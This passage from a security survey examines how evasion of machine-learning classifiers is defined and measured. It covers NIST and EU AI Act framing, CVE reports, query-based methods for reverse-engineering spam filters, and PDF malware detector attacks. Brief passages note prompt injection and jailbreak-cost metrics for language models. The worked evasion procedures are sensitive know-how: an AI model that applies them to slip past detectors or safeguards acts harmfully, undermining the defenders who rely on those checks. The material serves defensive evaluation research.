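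Several forms of poisoning appear under both integrity and availability, while evasion appears only under integrity. The energy-latency attack is the only attack on a finished classifier that appears under availability. In this attack, the attacker submits inputs that take an unusual amount of time or power to process. Barreno and colleagues described something similar in 2010, when they suggested that a spammer could slow down a filter by sending it many emails with images to analyse.

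The analysts' 9,000 decoys violate both integrity and availability as NIST defines them, but NIST's list of attacks has a place for them in only one of those categories. They violate integrity because they make the detector give the predictions that the attacker wants, and availability because they keep the analysts from getting reliable use of the detector.

For generative models, NIST adds a fourth objective, misuse, which covers attempts to get around the restrictions a developer places on a model's use. NIST lists prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that overrides the instructions a language model is supposed to follow, under all four objectives. That seems right, because what an attacker gains from a prompt injection depends on what the model can read and do. The same reasoning would justify listing evasion under more than one objective.

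Unlike NIST's voluntary guidance, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has legal force. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also make their systems resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

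Article 15 doesn't set an acceptable rate of successful evasion or specify what the attacker can do. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the European Commission is supposed to encourage. A provider could therefore comply by showing that its measures suit the risks, without proving that any stated attack fails.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many of the classifiers in evasion research would probably fall outside the article anyway. Spam filters are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Systems that protect critical infrastructure can be on that list, but the recitals exclude components used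 only for cybersecurity.

### Two vulnerability reports from March 2020

Organisations that handle ordinary software flaws have also had to decide what evasion violates. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm.

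Most of this work depends on CVE identifiers, labels that let everyone refer to the same flaw in the same product. Security staff use scanners to identify which version of a program a machine runs, then look up that version's known flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST operates, accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues explain that US rules require federal agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, and that people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD.

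The CVE Program has no strict definition of a vulnerability. An issue counts as one if the product's owner considers it a vulnerability. It should count if the body assigning identifiers finds that it violates the product's security policy, and it may count if it merely has a negative impact. An evasion attack can therefore get a CVE identifier without anyone having stated the policy it violates.

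This seems to have happened with Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes an attacker who, in the product up to 8 September 2019, can write emails that the filter scores too favourably, in order to deliver malicious mail. The entry does not name a policy. Every filter lets some malicious email through daily without anyone attacking the filter, so the policy can't be "no malicious email reaches an inbox". A more plausible policy is that attackers should not be able to get malicious mail through reliably, but that needs a number for "reliably" and a limit on the attacker's effort. Another possible policy is that outsiders should not learn how the filter scores mail.

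The severity scores suggest the last of these. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, partly by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, gives a CVSS version 2 score of 4.3, with a partial loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. Whoever chose these values apparently counted what the attacker learns about the filter but not the malicious mail that arrives as a result. NIST's taxonomy would class the arrival of that mail as a loss of integrity.

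The choice of objective makes no difference to the number. Version 2 computes impact as

10.41 · (1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a))

where c, i and a are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a partial loss counts as 0.275. One partial loss gives an impact of 2.9, whichever objective it falls under. If the scorer had moved the loss from confidentiality to integrity, the final score would still have been 4.3. Recording a partial loss of both would have raised it to 5.8.

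The score also depends on the version of the scoring system. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 4.3 ("medium") under version 2 and 3.7 ("low") under version 3. NVD has not provided an assessment under version 4. It classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a general category for programming errors, although Spring and colleagues point to a category written for recognition systems that mishandle adversarial inputs.

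Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) offers customers mitigations and points out that they commonly use the affected engine together with a second scoring service. This is a fair point about severity because, as in the network controller example, the outcome depends on the whole product, and a favourable score from one engine may not be enough to get a malicious email delivered. Differences in customers' settings also make the severity score harder to interpret, because the same flaw may pose different risks to different customers.

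It's unclear what would count as a fix. After a programmer patches an ordinary bug, a tester can run the old attack again and check the corrected code. Retraining a filter may block the emails that used to get through, but it will usually let through others that the tester has no list of. Telling outsiders less about the filter would address the loss of confidentiality in the official score, but it wouldn't change how the filter labels any email.

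The other report, VU#425163, applies to any neural network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its loss. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, published it on 19 March 2020. CERT/CC places the vulnerability in the algorithm and warns that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it, using anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

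CERT/CC also defines the flaw formally, as an attacker's ability to take an input x and find an x′ that differs from it by less than "some arbitrary" ε and receives a different label. This leaves the policy open because it doesn't fix ε. If ε can be as small as we like, the claim is false for almost every input, because a typical network's scores change continuously and a label with strictly the highest score keeps it under a small enough change. If ε can be large, every useful classifier has the flaw, since it must give different labels to some inputs. The definition also doesn't require the new label to be wrong.

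CERT/CC left the severity fields blank, and the form shows a base score of 0, so this vulnerability would rank last by score. But it is hard to see what CERT/CC could have entered, since the impact, as it explains, depends on the application. Its examples include a speech recogniser that transcribes whatever the attacker chooses and a car that changes lanes when it shouldn't. Spring and colleagues, three of whom also helped to write the note, add that the environment can create a vulnerability in an unchanged system. For example, stickers on stop signs became a threat to machine learning only when cars began to read the signs.

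CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which means including attack examples in the training data, and surrounding the model with other defences. In Spring and colleagues' terms, these are mitigations. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes no particular product, and no organisation is responsible for gradient descent as a standards body is for a protocol.

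An algorithm can have a CVE identifier, and Spring and colleagues cite the one for MD5, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, which violates a policy that cryptographers had stated in advance and that doesn't depend on what the files contain. Users could fix the problem by switching to a stronger function. VU#425163 has no CVE identifier, and in 2020 CERT/CC had no stronger classifier to recommend.

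## Spam filters: measuring security by the attacker's cost

Every spam filter in use lets some spam through, so none would be secure under a definition that forbids all evasion. An alternative is to measure security by what evasion costs the attacker, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor to a classifier. Here the attacker is a spammer who can change some of the words in an advertisement to get it past the filter. Researchers began calculating the cost of doing so in 2004, two years before Barreno and colleagues published their taxonomy.

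### The cheapest way past a small filter

Many spam filters are linear. They give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and flag the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 5.3 and gives "pills" a weight of 4.0, "cheap" 3.3, "free" 2.4, "thanks" −0.9 and "meeting" −2.1. An advertisement containing the first three words scores 9.7, so the spammer must lower the score by at least 4.4 to avoid being flagged. The spammer assigns each change a cost based on how much less effective it makes the advertisement.

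| Change | Reduction in score | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "free" | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Delete "cheap" | 3.3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Add "meeting" | 2.1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Add "thanks" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Delete "pills" | 4.0 | 10 | 0.4 |

The lowest-cost evasion is to delete "free" and add "meeting", which costs 4 and lowers the score to 5.2. A spammer who always chose the change with the largest score reduction per unit of cost would delete "free" and then "cheap", at a total cost of 5. Finding the lowest-cost combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly with thousands of words, though good approximations are quick to compute.

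The defender can raise the attacker's minimum cost to 5 by setting the threshold to 4.3, but the filter then blocks more legitimate mail. A filter that blocked all mail would make the attacker's cost infinite, so that cost can't be the only measure of a filter's quality.

### A spammer who pays for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, each with its own payoffs. The filter was naive Bayes, a linear filter whose weights reflect how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered, minus the cost of changing it, and nothing for a blocked one. The filter gained 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate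 message it blocked. With a penalty of 10, the filter should flag a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1.

The spammer leaves a message alone if it already passes the filter. Otherwise, the spammer finds the lowest-cost disguise and uses it if its cost is less than 20.

The filter's reply is to work backwards. For each incoming message x′, it finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

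P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and that before spammers adapt to the filter, x′ makes up two in a million spam messages and one in a million legitimate ones. The odds that x′ is spam are 2 to 1, so an ordinary filter passes it. Now suppose x′ is also the cheapest disguise for an advertisement that makes up 100 in a million spam messages. Once the spammer uses this disguise, the odds become 102 to 1, and the new filter flags x′.

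Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, under attack | Adapted filter, under attack |
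|---|---|---|---|
| Add words | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add characters | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Use synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adapted filter undid almost all of the damage from added text and blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

These results depend on how much each side knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know each other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. They consider this unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that the spammer believes the filter is an ordinary one, while the filter's designer knows exactly how the spammer will respond to it.

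A spammer who departed from the predicted strategy might do much better. In the example above, a spammer could delete "free" and "cheap" at a cost of 5 instead of using the best disguise, which has a cost of 4. The adapted filter would not consider the original advertisement a possible source of the resulting message, so it might well let the message through. The 93 missed messages therefore measure the filter's performance against one spammer, while a security definition would have to cover every spammer with the same budget.

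One way to get a more general result would be to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the question open for other costs and noted that computing an equilibrium would generally be intractable.

They also let the two sides keep adapting to each other, with the spammer adding words, and the game never settled. Adding words typical of legitimate mail helped the spammer in one round, but those words then appeared in so much spam that they no longer indicated legitimate mail. When the spammer dropped them, they became signs of legitimate mail again, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. A single number for this filter's security would depend on which round was measured.

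### Learning the filter by sending it mail

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, but they can open an account and see which of their test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such queries a spammer needs. The spammer starts with one message that the filter flags and one that passes, and has an ideal advertisement xᵃ. The cost of sending x instead is

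a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Writing c(x) = 0 for a message that passes filter c, the minimal adversarial cost is

MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0

In the small example it is 4. A family of filters is ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some procedure always finds a passing message of minimal cost with a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. If the procedure finds a message whose cost is within a factor k of the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable. Lowd and Meek limit only the number of queries, not the spammer's running time, which is what cryptography usually limits.

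Unlike a PAC guarantee, this definition makes no assumption about the distribution of messages. Learnability is usually desirable, but a defender would want a family of filters that is not ACRE learnable.

For linear filters with continuous features, the spammer can get within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost using a four-step procedure.

1. Change the flagged message into the passing one, a feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
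2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving to find a message very close to the filter's boundary.
3. Move every other feature until the label flips, which gives its weight relative to the first.
4. Return to the ideal advertisement and change only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

For the small filter, the last step would lower the value of the feature for "free" until the score had fallen by 4.4, at a cost of about 3.7. But the advertisement would then have to contain the word "free" minus 0.83 times. Features that record whether a word is present can only be 0 or 1, so the procedure doesn't work for them.

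Such on-or-off features are called Boolean, and they make the filter harder to learn. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. The spammer can still find a message that costs at most twice the minimum if every change costs the same. The procedure starts from the passing message and lists its differences from the ideal advertisement. It then removes differences one at a time, or replaces two with one, as long as the message still passes. If some passing message had fewer than half as many differences, one of them would lower the score more than some pair of the current ones, so the procedure could make another replacement.

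Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy model. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and used almost 290,000 features. They set the thresholds so strictly that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words, and each word added or disguised cost one unit. The table gives medians over the successful runs.

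| Filter | Words the spammer could try | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
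| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No successful run ended more than 50% above the minimum, although the proof allows 100%. The search failed in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, because the spammer never found a word that changed the label. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could probably get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

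The table gives two work factors, the number of words changed and the number of test messages sent, and lowering one can raise the other. Using the dictionary instead of the common words, the spammer gets past naive Bayes by changing 23 words instead of 34 but sends ten times as many test messages. Which word list is better for the spammer depends on how the provider treats test accounts. If it allowed each account 100 messages a day, the dictionary's 261,000 test messages would take 2,610 account-days, and a spammer might prefer to use the common words and accept a worse advertisement.

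ACRE learnability also has a weakness as a test of security, because a filter can be easy to evade even if it is not learnable. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes only two messages. The spammer already has one and can find the other only by luck or by trying a huge number of messages. If the other has the lower adversarial cost, the filter is not ACRE learnable. But the spammer can use the first message without making any queries, though how much that matters depends on whether that message can sell anything.

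### Finding a gap without mapping the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features works out all the weights of a linear filter before evading it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that this is unnecessary, and that near-optimal evasion can be easy even when learning the filter is hard.

Their result covers classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a linear filter with continuous features, both sets are convex. Barreno and colleagues' intrusion detector, which accepts any point within a distance R of the average, has a convex passing set. The number of queries needed to map the boundary of a general convex set grows exponentially with the number of features D, but an attacker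 needs to find only one low-cost point beyond the boundary.

Suppose the flagged set is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, as in Lowd and Meek's work. With D features, the points that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. The diamond has 2D corners, each of which differs from the ideal in only one feature. If the filter flags every corner, it also flags everything between them, because the flagged set is convex, so no evasion costs C or less. If a corner passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. The attacker can therefore test a cost with at most 2D queries, then try a higher or lower one. With 100 features and a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries, are enough to get within 10% of the minimum.

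The result depends heavily on how the attacker's costs add up. Nelson and colleagues consider costs of the form

A(x) = (Σ c_d · |x_d − x_dᴬ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where xᴬ is the attacker's ideal input and c_d is the weight of feature d. The sum of changes is p = 1, and ordinary Euclidean distance is p = 2.

| Cost function | Flagged set convex | Passing set convex |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | Polynomial number of queries | Generally hard |
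| p = 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial, with a randomised method |
| p above 1 | Exponential for close approximations | Polynomial, with a randomised method |

For Euclidean cost and a convex flagged set, they proved that any method which always gets within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum needs, in the worst case, at least

[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features and ε = 10%, this is about 2 × 10³⁷, which no attacker could send. It looks like the kind of guarantee a defender wants, but it applies only to attackers who insist on a nearly optimal evasion. For an attacker willing to pay twice the minimum, the bound falls to about 1.3 million queries. For one willing to pay slightly more than ten times the minimum, the corner method works again with a few thousand at most.

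An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. When the passing set is convex, the randomised method takes on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 features that is about ten billion queries, so a mail provider has little to fear from this method, although a better one may exist.

Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a real spammer has to send emails and may not know how to write one that produces the required values. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a longer treatment, considers features with extreme costs. Features that the attacker can't change cause no difficulty, because the search leaves them out, but features with zero cost remove the guarantee, because the only input that passes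 the filter may require arbitrarily large changes to them. Spam filters may well have zero-cost features, for example text that the recipient never sees.

### From one message to a score for the filter

The minimal adversarial cost is defined for one ideal message, but an engineer comparing two filters needs a single figure that covers all malicious messages. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) use the average minimal cost over these messages, which they call the "hardness of evasion". If each feature records whether a word is present, this is the average number of words a spammer must add or remove. Dropping features can make a filter easier to evade without changing its accuracy, so they choose the features that maximise the filter's ordinary performance plus a multiple of this average.

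The average number of changes needed to get past a filter can hide messages that need far fewer. Suppose one filter requires five changes to every message, while another requires one change to half of them and nine to the rest. Both average five, but a spammer who can choose between advertisements needs only one change to get past the second filter.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, report the whole distribution of evasion costs instead. For each budget B, they calculate the share of detected phishing sites that an attacker could not disguise at a cost of B or less. Their data describe 11,055 websites using 30 features, and each feature can be phishing-like, neutral or legitimate-looking. A change that an attacker can make within a day costs 1, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up a site's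 traffic, costs 4.

The four types of classifier tested had accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%. The median cost of evasion was 2 for each, the cost of making one superficial feature look fully legitimate. Three features accounted for more than 80% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions. One of the low-cost features was the site's security certificate, which attackers can get for free.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing the features matters more than the choice of classifier, and support this with a "cost floor" theorem. If at least half of the detected sites can evade a classifier through a single change of the lowest cost, the median cost can't exceed that lowest cost. This is true almost by definition, and its premise has to be checked for each classifier, because a different boundary might leave fewer sites able to evade detection with one such change. The evidence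 for their conclusion is the measurement on four classifiers. The conclusion is useful to defenders because it suggests they should stop relying on features that attackers can change in an afternoon. Dropping some features wasn't always enough, though. The median stayed at 2 for a set of eight features that favoured high-cost ones but included the security certificate, and it fell to 1 for a set of seven superficial features.

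Researchers have recently applied similar measures to language models, where the attacker looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per attempt by the success rate, then compares the result with that for an undefended model. If attackers send 30 messages per attempt and succeed 10% of the time, a success takes 300 messages on average. If they send the undefended model 10 messages per attempt and succeed half the time, a success takes 20, so the defence multiplies the attacker's effort by 15. This ratio holds only for the attack tested, and a better attack would lower it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding one jailbreak that works for most requests in a whole category of misuse.

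### Whose costs, and how many copies

These definitions replace the fixed perturbation set with a cost function, which assigns a cost to each change the attacker could make. The cost function also partly replaces the correct label. Nobody has to decide whether a heavily altered advertisement is still spam, because an alteration that ruins the sales pitch is supposed to cost the spammer more than it earns. Engineers can use the resulting number to compare two filters or decide which features to drop.

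This measure depends on the cost assigned to each change, and none of these researchers obtained those costs from attackers. If every word counts as one unit, deleting the product's name costs the same as deleting "the". Allagan and colleagues base their costs on how long phishing campaigns last, which is better than a guess, and they argue that only the order of the costs matters for their main conclusions. The median does depend on the scale, since doubling every cost would double it without making the detectors harder to evade. Two filters are comparable only under the same set of costs, and an attacker with different costs may rank them differently.

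Reuse is a more serious problem. Some costs recur with every copy of a message, such as the sales lost because the advertisement no longer says "free". Others arise once, such as the effort of searching for a message that passes. Suppose the search costs S, each delivered copy is worth v to the spammer, and the changes reduce that value by w. Sending N copies then yields a profit of

N · (v − w) − S

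If the disguise costs more per message (w) than a delivered message is worth (v), the attack loses money at any scale. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer refuses such disguises. But if w is less than v, even a very expensive search for a disguise pays off once the number of copies (N) is large enough. At a tenth of a cent per test message, the 119,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's experiment would cost $119. If each delivered copy earned a hundredth of a cent after the lost sales, the spammer would break even at about 1.2 million copies. A filter that took ten times as many queries to evade would only raise that to 12 million.

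The search cost therefore doesn't limit the harm. It also offers less protection once the first spammer sells the successful message to others, who pay nothing for the search. The calculation also assumes an attacker who wants a profit. Someone trying to get malware into one company may be willing to spend far more than any spammer, and the company's loss may be unrelated to the attacker's gain.

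The provider can limit N, however, by noticing repeated messages or retraining the filter. If it blocks the successful message after 10,000 copies, the $119 search costs the spammer about 1.2 cents per delivered copy. That is 100 times the cost per copy with a million copies, and far more than each copy earns. The minimal adversarial cost is the same in both cases because it is defined for a filter that never changes. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today would help against a retrained one tomorrow, but left the question for later work.

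## PDF malware: writing down what the attacker knows and can change

A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts, and a script can run as soon as someone opens the file. This makes PDFs a popular way to spread malware, and by 2012 researchers were training classifiers to recognise malicious ones by their structure. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, tested how well such detectors resist evasion. Earlier work on spam filters had looked for the smallest change that would get a message through. Biggio and colleagues instead limited how much the attacker could change and measured how much malware got past the detector within that limit. They first had to write down what their attacker wanted, knew and could do.

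### The template

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest version of the group's template. An analyst states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then uses these to work out the attacker's strategy, meaning the best attack available to that attacker.

| Part | What the analyst states | Choice in the PDF experiment |
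|---|---|---|
| Goal | The objective under attack, whether one particular input matters or any will do, and a quantity to maximise or minimise | Get a malicious file labelled legitimate with as much confidence as possible |
| Knowledge | How much the attacker knows of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and the detector's answers | Full: features, algorithm and parameters. Limited: features, algorithm and the detector's answers on 100 files |
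| Capability | Whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, and which features can change and by how much | Alter test files only, by adding up to 50 keywords and removing none |
| Strategy | The best attack under the other three parts | The solution of an optimisation problem |

The detector's features in this experiment are counts of about 100 keywords, which describe the types of objects in a PDF. Adding objects is easy, because the format lets anyone append a new version of a document to the old one, but removing an object may corrupt the file. The attacker can therefore raise the counts but not lower them. Biggio and colleagues altered the counts rather than actual files. They argue that building a file to match the altered counts is straightforward for PDFs, though not for every kind of malware.

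To evade the detector, a file's score only has to fall just below the threshold. But the defender could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly, so the attacker in this model tries to make the score as low as possible. Let x⁰ be the keyword counts of the original malicious file and g(x) the detector's score, which is negative for files it labels legitimate. The distance d(x, x⁰) is the number of added keywords. The attacker's problem is then to find

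x* = the x that minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

where x ≥ x⁰ means that no count goes down. With limited knowledge, the attacker trains a substitute detector on the real one's answers and minimises the substitute's score. The tester can raise the ceiling, d_max, step by step.

### Detection as the changes add up

The experiment used 500 malicious PDFs from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues randomly split these into equal training and test sets five times. To make the detectors comparable, they set each one's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then recorded the share of malicious files it missed as the attacker's allowance rose from 0 to 50 keywords.

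The linear detector, a support vector machine (SVM), missed almost all the malware after 5 to 10 additions. The same few additions work for nearly every file, because a linear detector's weights are fixed. An SVM with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade. A small neural network seemed much more robust, but this was due to a fault in the attack. An attacker with limited knowledge did almost as well, using a substitute detector trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector had.

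Each test set had only about 250 legitimate files, so a false positive rate of 0.5% is one or two files. That rate would also be high for a mail provider that scans a million documents a day. A threshold that flagged fewer legitimate files would let more malware through, even without an evasion attack.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack, because a detector that does best without an attacker may do worst with one. They call this plot a security evaluation curve. Here are two invented detectors with the same false positive rate.

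| Keywords added | Malware caught by A | Malware caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 92% |
| 10 | 30% | 85% |
| 50 | 2% | 10% |

An ordinary test would favour A, although B is much better against an attacker who adds ten keywords. If nothing limits how many keywords the attacker can add, only the last row matters, and both detectors fail. The curve resembles Allagan and colleagues' distribution of evasion costs, with a count of keywords in place of a price. Under the best possible attack, the curve can never rise as the limit on keywords increases, because an attacker who may add ten could choose to add only five. A measured curve reflects only the attacks that the testers found, so the true curve may be lower at every point.

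The choice of malware also affects the result. Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of detected malicious files that the attacker manages to disguise. Suppose one detector catches 95 of 100 malicious files and an attack disguises 38 of those 95, a success rate of 40%. Another detector catches only the 50 most obvious files, and the attack disguises 10 of those, a rate of 20%. The second detector looks more robust, but it misses 60 files in total, while the first misses 43. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) addresses this by attacking only the files that every detector in the comparison catches. Those files are easy to detect, so the paper also reports how much unaltered malware each detector catches.

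### Four dimensions of knowledge and control

Real attackers can fall anywhere between full knowledge and none. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial malware detector with a published architecture, private training data, and some known features and some secret ones, such as a file's reputation score. Neither of the usual labels, "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model and "black-box" for one who doesn't, fits this case well. Researchers had also used the labels inconsistently. The black-box attacker in one paper knew all the features, while in another the attacker had only the raw data.

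Their FAIL model grades the attacker on four dimensions:

- Features: the set R of features that the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm A′ that the attacker uses to build a substitute, which may differ from the defender's.
- Instances: the labelled examples S′ available to the attacker.
- Leverage: the set W of features that the attacker can change.

What an attacker knows (R) can differ from what the attacker can change (W). An attacker may know that a detector uses reputation scores but be unable to change them, or may unknowingly change a secret feature while altering something else. In the PDF experiment, the attacker with limited knowledge knows every feature and the type of algorithm, has 100 substitute files, and can change every count. The counts can only go up, but W doesn't include this limit, so an analyst would have to add it as a separate constraint.

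Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to audit earlier papers, checking whether each paper stated the attacker's limits on each dimension and whether it tested them. One evasion attack, for example, required complete knowledge of the model, but its paper did not discuss what the attacker knew about the features. When they restricted the attacker along more of these dimensions, an existing evasion attack worked less well than earlier tests had suggested.

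One concern is that a test may credit attackers with knowledge and control that no real attacker could get. Biggio and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which a detector does well only because the attacker in the test lacks certain information. They write that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic failures that nobody foresaw. FAIL can accommodate both concerns if the analyst treats the result as valid only while each secret is kept.

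### Which inputs the attacker may submit

Work on images usually assumed that the attacker could make only a small change to the pixels of a random image. Gilmer and colleagues found this assumption in well over fifty papers and asked which real attackers it describes. They sorted attackers by the inputs an attacker may submit.

| Permitted input | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
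| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds normal to a person | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
| Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

In many of these cases, an attacker would benefit from a less noticeable change but doesn't need one. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Even when a change must be invisible, the usual measures of distance poorly reflect how visible it is. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change by these measures.

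Malware authors can start from any program, as long as the result still does its damage. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that an attacker would take a random malicious file and change only a few of the features that the defender measures. This is also a fair objection to d_max in the PDF experiment. Biggio and colleagues argue for a limit on the grounds that larger files take longer to send and so infect fewer people, but fifty keywords add very little to a file.

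Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, faced the same problem when they attacked Gmail's malware scanning. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so changing 100 of them is no more conspicuous than changing 10. They still reported success by the number of changed bytes, because it gives some idea of how difficult the attack is and lets them compare defences. The keyword count is useful for the same reasons, but it isn't a limit a malware author has to respect.

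A limit can instead follow the structure of the file. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the attacker insert or delete anything within a set number of the main branches of the PDF's tree. The branch that holds the pages can alone produce 2¹¹⁹⁵ different feature vectors, so even an attacker confined to one branch has enormous freedom. Chen and colleagues could prove, rather than test, that a classifier resists attackers within such limits, but the proof doesn't cover attackers who ignore them. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that about half the attempts in a newer attack that ignores the limits got past this kind of detector. They report a figure of 50.8%, but their wording leaves unclear whether this is the share of attacks that succeeded or failed.

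### Why the test has to adapt to the defence

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a PDF detector in 2013 and attacked it themselves. When the detector used an SVM with a curved boundary, the most aggressive attack they could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the boundary was too complicated for an attacker to work backwards from, but had no proof that the detector was robust. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear detectors and was too simple for this one. Later that year, Šrndić and Laskov co-authored the PDF experiment, in which an attack designed for curved boundaries succeeded. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, calls this the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion.

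The neural network in that experiment shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The attack changed a file in whatever direction lowered the network's score fastest. But the score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the attack had no direction to follow and stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then changed the objective to also favour files resembling legitimate ones, and many more attacks succeeded, even though the network, the attacker's knowledge and the limit on additions stayed the same.

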